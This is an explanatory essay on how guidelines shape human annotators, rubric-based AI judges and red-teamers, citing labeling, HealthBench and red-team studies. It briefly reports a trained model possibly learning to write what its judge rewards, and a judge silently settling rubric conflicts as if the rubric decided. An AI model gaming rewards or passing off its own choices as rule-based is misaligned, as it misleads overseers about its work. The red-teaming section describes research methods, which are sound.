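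Their proposal to repeat some questions is more convincing. A company could show each labeler 5% to 8% of the items again, well after the first time, and look for people who contradict themselves. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. This catches people who guess, without requiring anyone to agree with the designers. It can't catch a labeler who consistently misunderstands the task, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the company meant informative.

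Instructors also have more influence when labelers' opinions are unstable. People with firm opinions may resist a guideline they dislike, but people who are making up their minds on the spot will probably use whatever standard they are given. Their answers would then become more consistent, and a company could easily mistake the effect of its own guideline for a preference the labelers already had.

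### Political questions in the guidelines

Under the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. Clinton has never served time in prison, which anyone can verify, so labelers who follow this guideline will be more accurate whatever they think of her.

A guideline on a disputed political value has no such check. Suppose a company tells labelers to mark an answer as biased if it calls a wealth tax fair, but not if it calls the tax unfair. Labelers who follow the rule will agree with each other and with the company's gold labels. New labelers given the same guidelines will prefer the model trained on those labels. Every routine check will look good even though the model has learned to favor one side.

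The company could test how much the guideline matters by giving one group of labelers the guideline, a second group its reverse, and a third group no rule on taxes. Outsiders would at least need to see the guidelines before they could run such a test.

Coyne recommends giving a representative group of the public a binding say in political controversies. One example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to discuss it. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy. I find this unpersuasive for plain facts. A majority might vote for the model to withhold a true answer, and even if the vote was fair, users who wanted the answer would remain uninformed.

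The case for letting the public decide is stronger on questions of values, such as whether a model should express an opinion on wealth taxes. Companies still have a legitimate interest in how their products respond, which Coyne considers strongest on matters of style. A company that decides the political questions itself remains responsible for the result. Presenting labelers' rankings as the public's view would be misleading when the labelers were applying company policy.

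## Annotators who label offensive and harmful text

Social media companies and AI developers pay people to mark posts or requests as hateful, offensive or dangerous, and then train models on the labels. Further checking would not settle the correct label for many of these items. For example, two people can understand a joke about religion equally well and still disagree about whether it is offensive.

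### Asking for opinions or for one standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to handle such disagreement. In *descriptive annotation*, the instructor invites annotators' own views, and the labels work like a detailed survey. A researcher needs labels of this kind to learn what different people find hateful. In *prescriptive annotation*, annotators set their own views aside and apply a single view the instructor has written into the guidelines. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs this approach, and its annotators have the role Coyne calls extending the designers' judgment.

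Surveying annotators' opinions and having them apply prescriptive guidelines are both hard to do well. A fair survey takes many annotators per post, and one project that recruited 641 people had them rate only 15 posts. Prescriptive guidelines would ideally settle every case, but none do. Röttger and colleagues complain that many datasets fall between these two approaches. For example, a 2017 collection of Twitter posts gave annotators a brief definition of hate speech that partly depended on what the writer seemed to intend. The resulting labels represent neither a clear policy nor a cross-section of opinion.

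To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators in the UK into three groups, which all labeled the same 200 posts from that collection. The researchers chose posts on which the original three annotators had split two to one.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
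| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The short definition said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group. People who read it agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the disagreements in both groups tended to be about the same posts. The researchers also told only the prescriptive group to disregard their personal feelings, but that one-sentence instruction is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The detailed guidelines probably produced most of the agreement.

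None of these figures measures accuracy, because the posts had no established right answers. If a guideline defined a post as hateful if and only if it contained a slur, annotators would agree almost perfectly. But they would flag a woman's post quoting the slur a stranger shouted at her, and pass a politely worded call to drive her family out of town. If the company's policy is to remove slurs, these labels apply it correctly, but they are poor evidence about which posts are hateful.

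A company could use gold labels to test whether annotators apply the policy as intended, but Röttger and colleagues measured only whether annotators agreed with each other. They argue that another advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that people can read the rules and object to them. This depends on the company publishing the rules. The public saw the 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators because a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

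### Telling annotators who probably wrote a post

Annotators sometimes misjudge a post because they lack information. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are ordinary. An automated toxicity detector of the time scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at less than 10%. A model the researchers trained on the 2017 Twitter collection marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

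They then asked online workers, about 75% of them white, to judge 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw a computer's guess at its dialect, or a note that the writer was probably Black. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers fell:

| What workers learned about the writer | Offensive to you? | Could be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.9% | 42.5% |
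| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Apart from the small effect of dialect on what workers themselves found offensive, these differences are too large to be chance.

The instructions gave workers a conclusion as well as information about who was speaking, so the results don't establish that this information improved their judgment. The instructions said that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority" and named two expressions that are harmless in African American English. The version about race also gave worked examples, including a joke by a Black writer about losing at basketball that the researchers had marked as not toxic. It warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get less work. Even if every group saw this warning, only the primed groups had a strong hint about what the researchers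 wanted.

The conclusion may well be right, since linguists have documented that speakers of the dialect use these words without offense. But the experiment can't show whether workers became better at telling friendly tweets from hostile ones or just more reluctant to call any tweet by a Black writer offensive. The researchers could have asked speakers of the dialect to pick out the hostile tweets, then checked whether primed workers still flagged them. They could also have told some workers the dialect without giving the advice, and told others a false dialect. If workers excused a tweet equally often whether its label was true or false, they would be relying on the label rather than the tweet's content.

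### Asking about facts or about a rule

An instructor can change the labels annotators give without telling them anything about the item. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four made-up rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a code for online comments. Each rule banned anything with any of three features. High sugar content, for example, was one of the features banned by the meal policy.

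One group of participants said whether each of three features was present, without hearing about the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a participant saw any of the features. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict. Each group gave 20 judgments on each of 2,000 items per rule.

Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but people who judged features produced more violations. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothing and comments. The researchers suggest that people gave close cases the benefit of the doubt when a verdict might harm somebody. In signal detection terms, they required more evidence before finding a violation.

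Careless answers may explain part of the gap. If a careless participant wrongly says yes to each feature 5% of the time, asking about three features produces a false violation about 14% of the time, while asking a single question about the rule produces one only 5% of the time. However, for 11 of the 12 features, participants who had read the rule were also less likely to report the feature, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the whole gap.

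Participants who read the rule learned what their answers would be used for, but not which verdict to give. To test whether knowing the purpose explained the difference in answers, Balagopalan and colleagues told another group why they were being asked about the features, for example to decide whether a comment was respectful. This group's answers still differed from those of people who judged the rule directly, so being asked for a verdict seems to matter in itself.

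The evidence is weakest for the setting closest to offensive text. The two groups gave significantly different labels to only 3.5% of the individual comments, and a test at the usual 5% level can produce that many differences by chance. Their average labels across all 2,000 comments did differ reliably, so the effect is probably real but small.

The effect still carried over to models. On comments, a small language model trained on direct verdicts was 5.5% more accurate than the same model trained on features, while switching to a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%. The researchers scored the models against direct verdicts, which favors training on them, but that standard is sensible for a system meant to judge as people do.

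### Guidelines that divide groups

Disagreement matters more when it correlates with annotators' politics, race or age, because a company that hires mostly one kind of person will train its model on that group's judgments. In Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 262 Americans rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, without detailed guidelines. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ reliably.

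Black readers can find particular words in African American English harmless and still find Reddit comments in general more offensive than other readers do. An instruction to be lenient toward the dialect is therefore no reason to assume that Black readers find other text less offensive.

Pei and Jurgens also found that the comments' original scores correlated more strongly with white annotators' average ratings (0.66) than with Black or Asian annotators' averages (about 0.4), and they suspect that the original annotators were mostly white. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each comment had about nine ratings from a sample that matched the US population, and the average for Black annotators was often a single person's rating. Averages of so few ratings are noisy and would correlate less with the original scores regardless of the annotators' race.

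Guidelines can widen or narrow such gaps. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, recruited 1,013 Americans in roughly equal numbers of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. They had to pick out arguments among 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. Each person followed one of four guidelines adapted from earlier projects. The table shows whether groups differed significantly in how often they gave each label:

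| What counts as an argument | Political gap | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opinionated claim | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| A statement that clearly supports or opposes something about the topic | Significant | Significant | Not significant |
| A claim with evidence or reasoning | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Evidence that clearly supports or opposes something about the topic | Significant | Significant | Significant |

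Conservative men marked more sentences as arguments than the other groups did under the last three guidelines. These guidelines changed the question but gave annotators no additional facts about cloning or wages. Annotators can recognize an opinion with little sympathy for it, but their judgment of whether a statement really supports a position may depend on whether they find the reasoning convincing. This explanation is speculative, and gaps of similar size can be statistically significant under one guideline but not another.

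Under the first guideline, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they marked arguments, but they often picked different sentences, and agreement was low. Under every guideline, conservative men agreed least with the other groups. A company that compared only how often each group marked an argument would miss these disagreements.

No group's labels can be called wrong, because there was no independent fact about how much reasoning makes an argument. The gap between groups would be a finding in a survey of opinion, but for a company that wants everyone to apply the same definition, it is a sign of a problem, because it means people read the definition differently.

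### Examples that annotators copy

Instructors usually add examples because definitions are hard to apply, but examples can also teach unintended habits. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks, which are collections of questions for testing language models. Paid workers had written the questions after reading instructions with an average of about eight examples.

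The researchers identified the most common word pattern in each benchmark's examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions that workers wrote had this pattern. In one benchmark, 36% of the examples and about 60% of the workers' test questions included the phrase "What is the name". In another, which tests common sense about how long events last, every example and 88% of the questions began with "how long".

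"How long" is an obvious way to ask about duration, so workers may have used it without copying the examples. The researchers therefore had ten people write questions for these two benchmarks with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without them. "What is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The exact figures are uncertain with so few writers, but the examples seem to have had a substantial effect.

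If the same pattern fills both the training questions and the test questions, a model can score well by learning to handle the pattern. The researchers trained a smaller and a larger version of T5, a language model from 2019, and scored its answers from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the six benchmarks on which they tested both versions:

| Model | Training questions | Score on test questions with the pattern | Score on test questions without it |
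|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Only those with the pattern | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Smaller | All | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| Larger | Only those with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Larger | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The benchmarks overstated how well the smaller model could answer differently worded questions. The larger model had much less trouble, at least after training on all the questions. Both models are tiny compared with those of 2026, so the size of this effect is now mainly of historical interest. The copying by human writers is still relevant because people still learn annotation tasks from examples.

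*Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) gave the name *guideline bias* to the unintended bias that comes from how an instructor words the guidelines and chooses the examples. The paper studied conversations about movies in which one person played a digital assistant. The assistants' guidelines were 324 words long and contained forms of the word "like" 20 times. Assistants used "like" in their first message in 72% of conversations, and 58% of the people who received such a message used the word in their first reply.

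The paper's evidence that this harmed models is weaker. A model that detected people's movie preferences scored 79.1 on the original conversations and 5.3 points less when the researchers replaced "like" with "am out of this world passionate about". Few people talk that way, and replacing "like" with "love" lowered the score by only 0.3 points. On comments from Reddit, the score fell by 13.2 points. Training on more varied wording recovered only 1.6 of those points, so most of the drop probably had other causes, such as the difference between speech and written comments.

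Hansen and Søgaard also analyzed conversations about booking movie tickets, for which the original project used two sets of guidelines. One listed the movie, the city and the theater in that order, and the other reversed it. The movie came up before the city in 75% of conversations under the first set and 57% under the second. Under both sets, the city came up before the theater about 90% of the time, and the movie came up before the theater almost as often. People followed the order in the guidelines only when they had no strong habit of their own.

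All these workers were writing text, not judging it. Examples might narrow judgments in a similar way, though neither study tested this. If every example of a hateful post contained a slur, annotators might start to look for slurs, regardless of the definition.

### Changing the definition in 2026

The experiment with the 200 Twitter posts changed the question, the amount of guidance and the content of the guidance at the same time. A newer experiment, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), varied the content and length of definitions separately. In it, 354 Americans rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, the researchers took three definitions from the research literature, wrote a short and a long version of each, and randomly assigned participants to one of the six versions.

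The choice of definition affected all four kinds of rating, with the largest effect on linguistic bias. Ratings of linguistic bias averaged 3.77 when the definition concerned slanted word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The definition's length made a reliable difference only for linguistic bias, where longer versions raised the average from 3.24 to 3.50.

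This seems to conflict with the finding that detailed guidelines greatly increase agreement. The likely reason is that the longer definitions only explained the same idea more fully and deliberately left out borderline cases. Agreement between people with the same definition stayed low, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was only slightly higher with the longer versions. Extra text probably helps people agree when it specifies how to label cases they would otherwise decide for themselves.

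Participants who read about demeaning labels were no less accurate than those who read about word choice, but the two groups were answering different questions under the same name. A developer who merged their annotations would be mixing two measurements. Wessel and colleagues cite a review of 115 media bias datasets, most of which used varying and often unstated definitions.

They also report that annotators' politics had little effect, less than 0.1 points. If that limit applies to each step on their eight-point political scale, as it would in an ordinary regression, very liberal and very conservative annotators could still differ by up to 0.7 points. So the result doesn't overturn the political gaps found in the argument experiment.

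AI models now do much of this labeling, and the same study gave the definitions to four of them. Most responded to the choice of definition more strongly than people did. For gender bias, the largest difference between definitions was 0.34 points for people, 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.96 for GPT-4o. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, barely responded, because it found almost no gender bias under any definition. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so a developer could not have told from their answers that another definition would have changed the result.

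Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, while models follow the wording of the definition. Memory could also explain some of the difference, because models received the definition again with every article, while people had to click to reopen it and mostly didn't.

Relabeling safety data may improve a classifier only slightly. *WildGuardMix* is a public collection of requests to AI models, labeled by whether they are harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) replaced its labels with new ones from human annotators and trained the same kind of safety classifier on each set. With the new labels, the average score on held-out tests, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The tests have their own labels, so this gain means closer agreement with whoever wrote those labels. Annotators agreed most about requests that were completely harmful or completely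 safe. Guidelines have the most influence on the requests in between.

Some projects now ask annotators to record why they chose a label. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people who rated AI-generated images could say they were unsure whether an image was harmful, but had to give a reason. If an image conflicted with a value that the form did not list, they had to explain in their own words. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators who apply a fixed policy record which guideline they used for each item, because most projects lose this information. A company that later decides a guideline was mistaken could then find the labels that depended on it and redo only those.

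## AI models that judge by a written rubric

Developers now often give the labeler's job to a language model. The model judge receives a user's request, one or two answers and usually a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. It returns a score or picks the better answer. Developers use these judgments to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

A rubric for a question about a bad cold might award 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, award 5 for listing warning signs, and deduct 8 for recommending leftover antibiotics. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 7 of the 12 available points, or 58%.

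Researchers can isolate the effect of instructions more easily in models than in people. They can't make a juror forget an instruction about eyewitnesses, so they have to compare different jurors. A model judge normally keeps no memory between runs, so it can grade the same answers with and without a rubric. Its verdicts may still vary by chance. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran judges five times with identical prompts. The runs agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89) when the randomness setting was near zero, but much less (0.39) at a higher setting. Researchers therefore need to rerun a judge with an unchanged prompt before they attribute a difference to the instruction.

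### From human labels to rubric rewards

Subasic and colleagues trace the use of model judges to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers using written principles about harm, then used its choices in place of human labels to train a model to be harmless. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

By 2025, developers were using rubrics written for individual requests as well as those general principles. During training, they rewarded a model according to how well its answer met the rubric for that request. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, for instance, applied this method to research tasks.

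In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each request before training began. A judge then scored each criterion 1 if met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not met, and the weighted average became the rubric score. The final reward combined this score with the judge's overall impression of the answer and, where possible, automatic checks of requirements such as word limits. Nobody labeled any answers. Because GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, the judge's instructions mostly reflected GPT-5's idea of a good answer.

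### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, an influential test of rubric grading that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criterion that deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

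OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench and compared its verdicts with physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the comparison used 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The measure of agreement, macro F1, gives equal weight to performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but get a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, it scored 0.707, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) found a similar result for another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 against 0.672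 for physicians.

This is good evidence that these graders agree with physicians on how to apply the criteria about as well as physicians agree with each other. But the comparison covered only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation, and the result doesn't directly validate how the models grade those. It also doesn't show that the rubrics include everything that matters.

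Better grading instructions might not make the physicians agree much more. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. Adding the missing information might help, although such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

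Graders can also differ in strictness. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tested Chinese medical models, found that GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge tuned to match physicians did, for all 11 models. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts thought an answer failed a criterion. But the judges were generally stricter than the experts, so this doesn't show that they were good at telling which answers met a criterion and which didn't.

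### General and specific rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges that had no rubric, wrote their own or received one written by people. The judges chose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, and their choices were checked against labels from earlier datasets. The researchers favored pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was much longer. Many judges without a rubric were right less than half the time. Judges that wrote their own rubrics were right about 58% of the time, and human rubrics raised accuracy by roughly another 27 percentage points.

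The rubric writers saw only the request, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the winning answer. This makes the result more convincing, though part of the gain may come from preferences the writers shared with the people who labeled the answers.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) used HealthBench to compare judging with no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared among conversations, and the criteria for the particular question. Judges picked the better answer most often when given the question's own criteria. However, the better answers came from physicians, and the worse ones from a model told to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. A rubric for the right question should easily expose such answers, so the test probably overstates how much these criteria help judges spot ordinary mistakes.

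In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a plausible falsehood. They measured how often the correct answer got the higher score, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5. More specific rubrics improved this result and narrowed the gap between weak and strong judges. On the hardest falsehoods, the most specific rubrics gave 0.792, which fell to 0.662 when the researchers removed the criteria that checked particular facts.

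A rubric of this kind works much like an answer key. The model that wrote the most specific rubrics had background information about the correct answers, and it passed this information on to the judge, along with any mistakes.

### Accuracy and agreement with the author

Weng and colleagues tested their rewards partly on tasks that a program can check. After training, all four of their models followed precise instructions, such as length limits, more reliably. Scores on one such test, IFEval, rose by 2.1 to 12.1 points. Their method also raised a model judge's score on choosing among answers to math problems from 70.9 to 84.7.

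These gains are in accuracy, but they can't be attributed to the rubrics alone, because the method also used overall impressions and automatic checks. One model, Qwen3-4B, improved by 3.1 points on IFEval and 20.4 on a creative writing test. Creative writing has no independently correct answer, so the larger gain may partly mean that the model learned to write what this kind of judge scores highly.

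For tasks without a checkable answer, it matters whom researchers compare the judge with. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found 89.3% agreement between its judge and two of the paper's own authors on whether answers met 664 criteria, which shows that the judge applied the criteria much as they did. *RubricsTree* (2026) made a more independent comparison, between judges of AI health advice and six experts who had not helped prepare the rubrics. Agreement on scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.291 for a judge given general principles and 0.876 for one given detailed rubrics. Even independent experts may not reveal what a rubric leaves out if they grade criterion by criterion.

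### Faults that are not on the list

Farrow and colleagues tested for missing criteria by planting errors. One model answered medical questions, and another inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or an unsupported diagnosis, and left the rest unchanged. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

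On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie between the sound answer and the altered one. The overall measure was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. The sound answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinicians strongly agreed that these could matter.

The answer about a bad cold would still get 58% if it also recommended a hundred times the safe dose of a painkiller, because no criterion mentions painkillers. A careful physician would notice the overdose, but a judge that checks only the listed criteria cannot deduct points for it.

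Adding criteria for known types of error helped. One criterion caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, but it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after the judge's training data ended. Checking claims against search results caught about 78% of the planted errors in answer pairs with equal rubric scores, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those claims may have been wrong, and the rate of false alarms is unknown.

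Missing criteria can do more damage when the scores are used as rewards in training, because the model is rewarded for covering the listed points and not penalized for mistakes the rubric leaves out. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and others in which training on rubric rewards made answers more complete but less factually accurate. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used award points for desirable content, so adding material gives an answer more chances to earn points.

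### Wording and numbering

*PReMISE* (2026) points out that changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures. That is desirable if the new rubric describes a different quality, but judges also react to changes that shouldn't matter.

Subasic and colleagues gave five models differently worded versions of the same instructions, asking whether a reply was "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. Ten people who rated answers under similar rewordings had a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.80. The models' average was far lower, though the paper gives it as 0.40 in one place and 0.24 in another. The models were more consistent when they judged whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) than when they judged the general quality of a conversation (0.26).

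Some of the models' inconsistency may be reasonable. Annotators scored the different versions only 76 out of 100 on whether they were the same task, so small differences in meaning remained. But the people in the study saw those differences too, and their ratings changed much less than the models' did.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale's levels while keeping their descriptions. A judge that relied on the descriptions would give equivalent scores once they were converted back to the original numbering. The converted scores agreed with the originals no better than scores from a simple rerun did in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the renumbering affected every judge to some degree.

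A weak judge may also respond too little to the rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and gave them to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The verdict should have reversed every time, but did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Stronger judges would probably do better.

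### Conflicts the rubric does not settle

A rubric can be clear about every criterion and still not determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get to a campus. One answer offers two options and mentions the cost, and the other recommends one option in a few words. If the rubric values all four features but doesn't rank them, either answer could win.

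OpenAI told its labelers on the InstructGPT project whether to prioritize helpfulness or harmlessness when the two conflicted. If its rubric has no such instruction, a model may settle the conflict itself and present the result as if it came from the rubric.

Pan and colleagues told six models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The models had to call a pair undecided if each answer won on at least one criterion, and were forbidden to count criteria. They handled every clear case correctly but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicting cases. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers. In all 577 cases where a model stuck with the same answer, that answer had won on more criteria, so the choice matched the counting rule the researchers had forbidden.

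Models that reason before they answer mostly avoid this failure, and broke the rule only twice in 9,720 similar judgments. But a model can't deduce a priority that the instructor never chose. When the rubric had no rule for conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Even with a precise rule, people can score the individual criteria differently. In a separate analysis of human ratings, Pan and colleagues applied one rule to each person's criterion scores and compared the result with that person's overall preference. The result contradicted the preference only 0.6% of the time. When the researchers substituted the average of other people's criterion scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. So even if everyone accepted a company's rule, its judge's verdicts could still often differ from a given user's preferences.

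### Criteria drift

People who write rubrics often change their criteria once they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this *criteria drift*. They watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool that suggested criteria and then tested automated checks against the users' grades. Most participants graded lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets.

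Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" should count if it came from the hashtag "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

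The instructor is therefore learning from the answers while teaching the judge. Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault probably improves the rubric. But participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realized that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The study had no independent standard that could distinguish these explanations, and nine participants are too few to show how common either is.

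Drift also makes early grades unreliable as gold labels, because the instructor may no longer agree with them. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. Regrading the first examples after the criteria settle would catch some of these problems. Writing the rubric before seeing any answers, as Zhang and colleagues' rubric writers did, keeps a model's output from lowering the standard, but the writers may not anticipate some of the model's mistakes.

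### Validating judges by agreement

Developers sometimes use several model judges and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026) tested a way to fix such rubrics without human labels. They identified the criteria that five judges disagreed on most, had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify those criteria, and ran the judges again on new items.

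| Material judged | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench answers | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Conversations | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The rows use different measures of agreement with people. Only the increase for news summaries met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance for an effect. For those summaries, the clearer rubric made the judges agree more with one another but didn't detectably change their agreement with experts. Presumably the clarifications led the judges to interpret a disputed criterion the same way, though not necessarily as the experts did.

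The researchers also clarified the same number of other criteria, chosen at random. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after these edits than after the edits to the disputed criteria, though the differences could be due to chance. A developer who looked only at agreement among the judges would have chosen the edits to the disputed criteria.

Checking a judge against human labels is useful, but the result may hold only for the data in the check. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that changes to a rubric can leave a judge's agreement with a benchmark intact yet lower its agreement on other data, by up to 27.9% for harmlessness. Besides running the usual benchmark, developers therefore need to compare the judge's grades with independent labels for a sample of the material it will grade, and repeat that comparison whenever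 someone edits the rubric.

Planted errors can help where human labels share the rubric's blind spots, as long as the test includes sound answers too.

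## Red-teamers told what to look for

A model judge grades answers that someone else has collected, but a red-teamer also decides what to ask. If the instructions lead red-teamers to neglect a topic, the gap is hard to notice afterward, because there are no conversations about it to recheck.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations about medicines. If red-teamers hold *n* such conversations and recognize bad advice when they see it, the chance that they find the problem at least once is

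1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 10% for 10 conversations and 95% for 300. An instruction to ask about medicines could make that difference without improving anyone's judgment.

Instructions also affect the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply. Suppose 20% of attempts to get help with crimes succeed, as do 5% of attempts to get insults. A team that devotes 80% of its attempts to crimes and the rest to insults will report a rate of 17%. If those proportions are reversed, the team will report 8% for the same model.

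### Anthropic's open instructions

An early exercise at Anthropic left red-teamers mostly free to choose what to look for. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers. The instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and listed a few example topics. They also told workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful".

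Reviewers later sorted 1,000 of the conversations by type of harm. The most common types were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were less common. To protect workers, the researchers had encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, which may have steered them away from the most disturbing ones.

Pay may have mattered too. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one sentence with a few words changed. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, so the collection largely reflects what they thought to try.

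Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although their training data included Python programs. Ganguli and colleagues could have suggested this in the instructions, but chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found kinds of failure that do not appear in the crowdworkers' data. Adding code to the example topics would probably have produced some attempts, though workers might then have copied the example, as people writing benchmark questions did.

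### Assigned rules and groups

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method that gives red-teamers much less freedom. In the study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program wrote separate instructions for each conversation. It picked a rule for the red-teamer to make the model break, such as a ban on promoting hatred, and specified how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, it also picked a race, a gender or a combination of the two as the target. Red-teamers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before they started.

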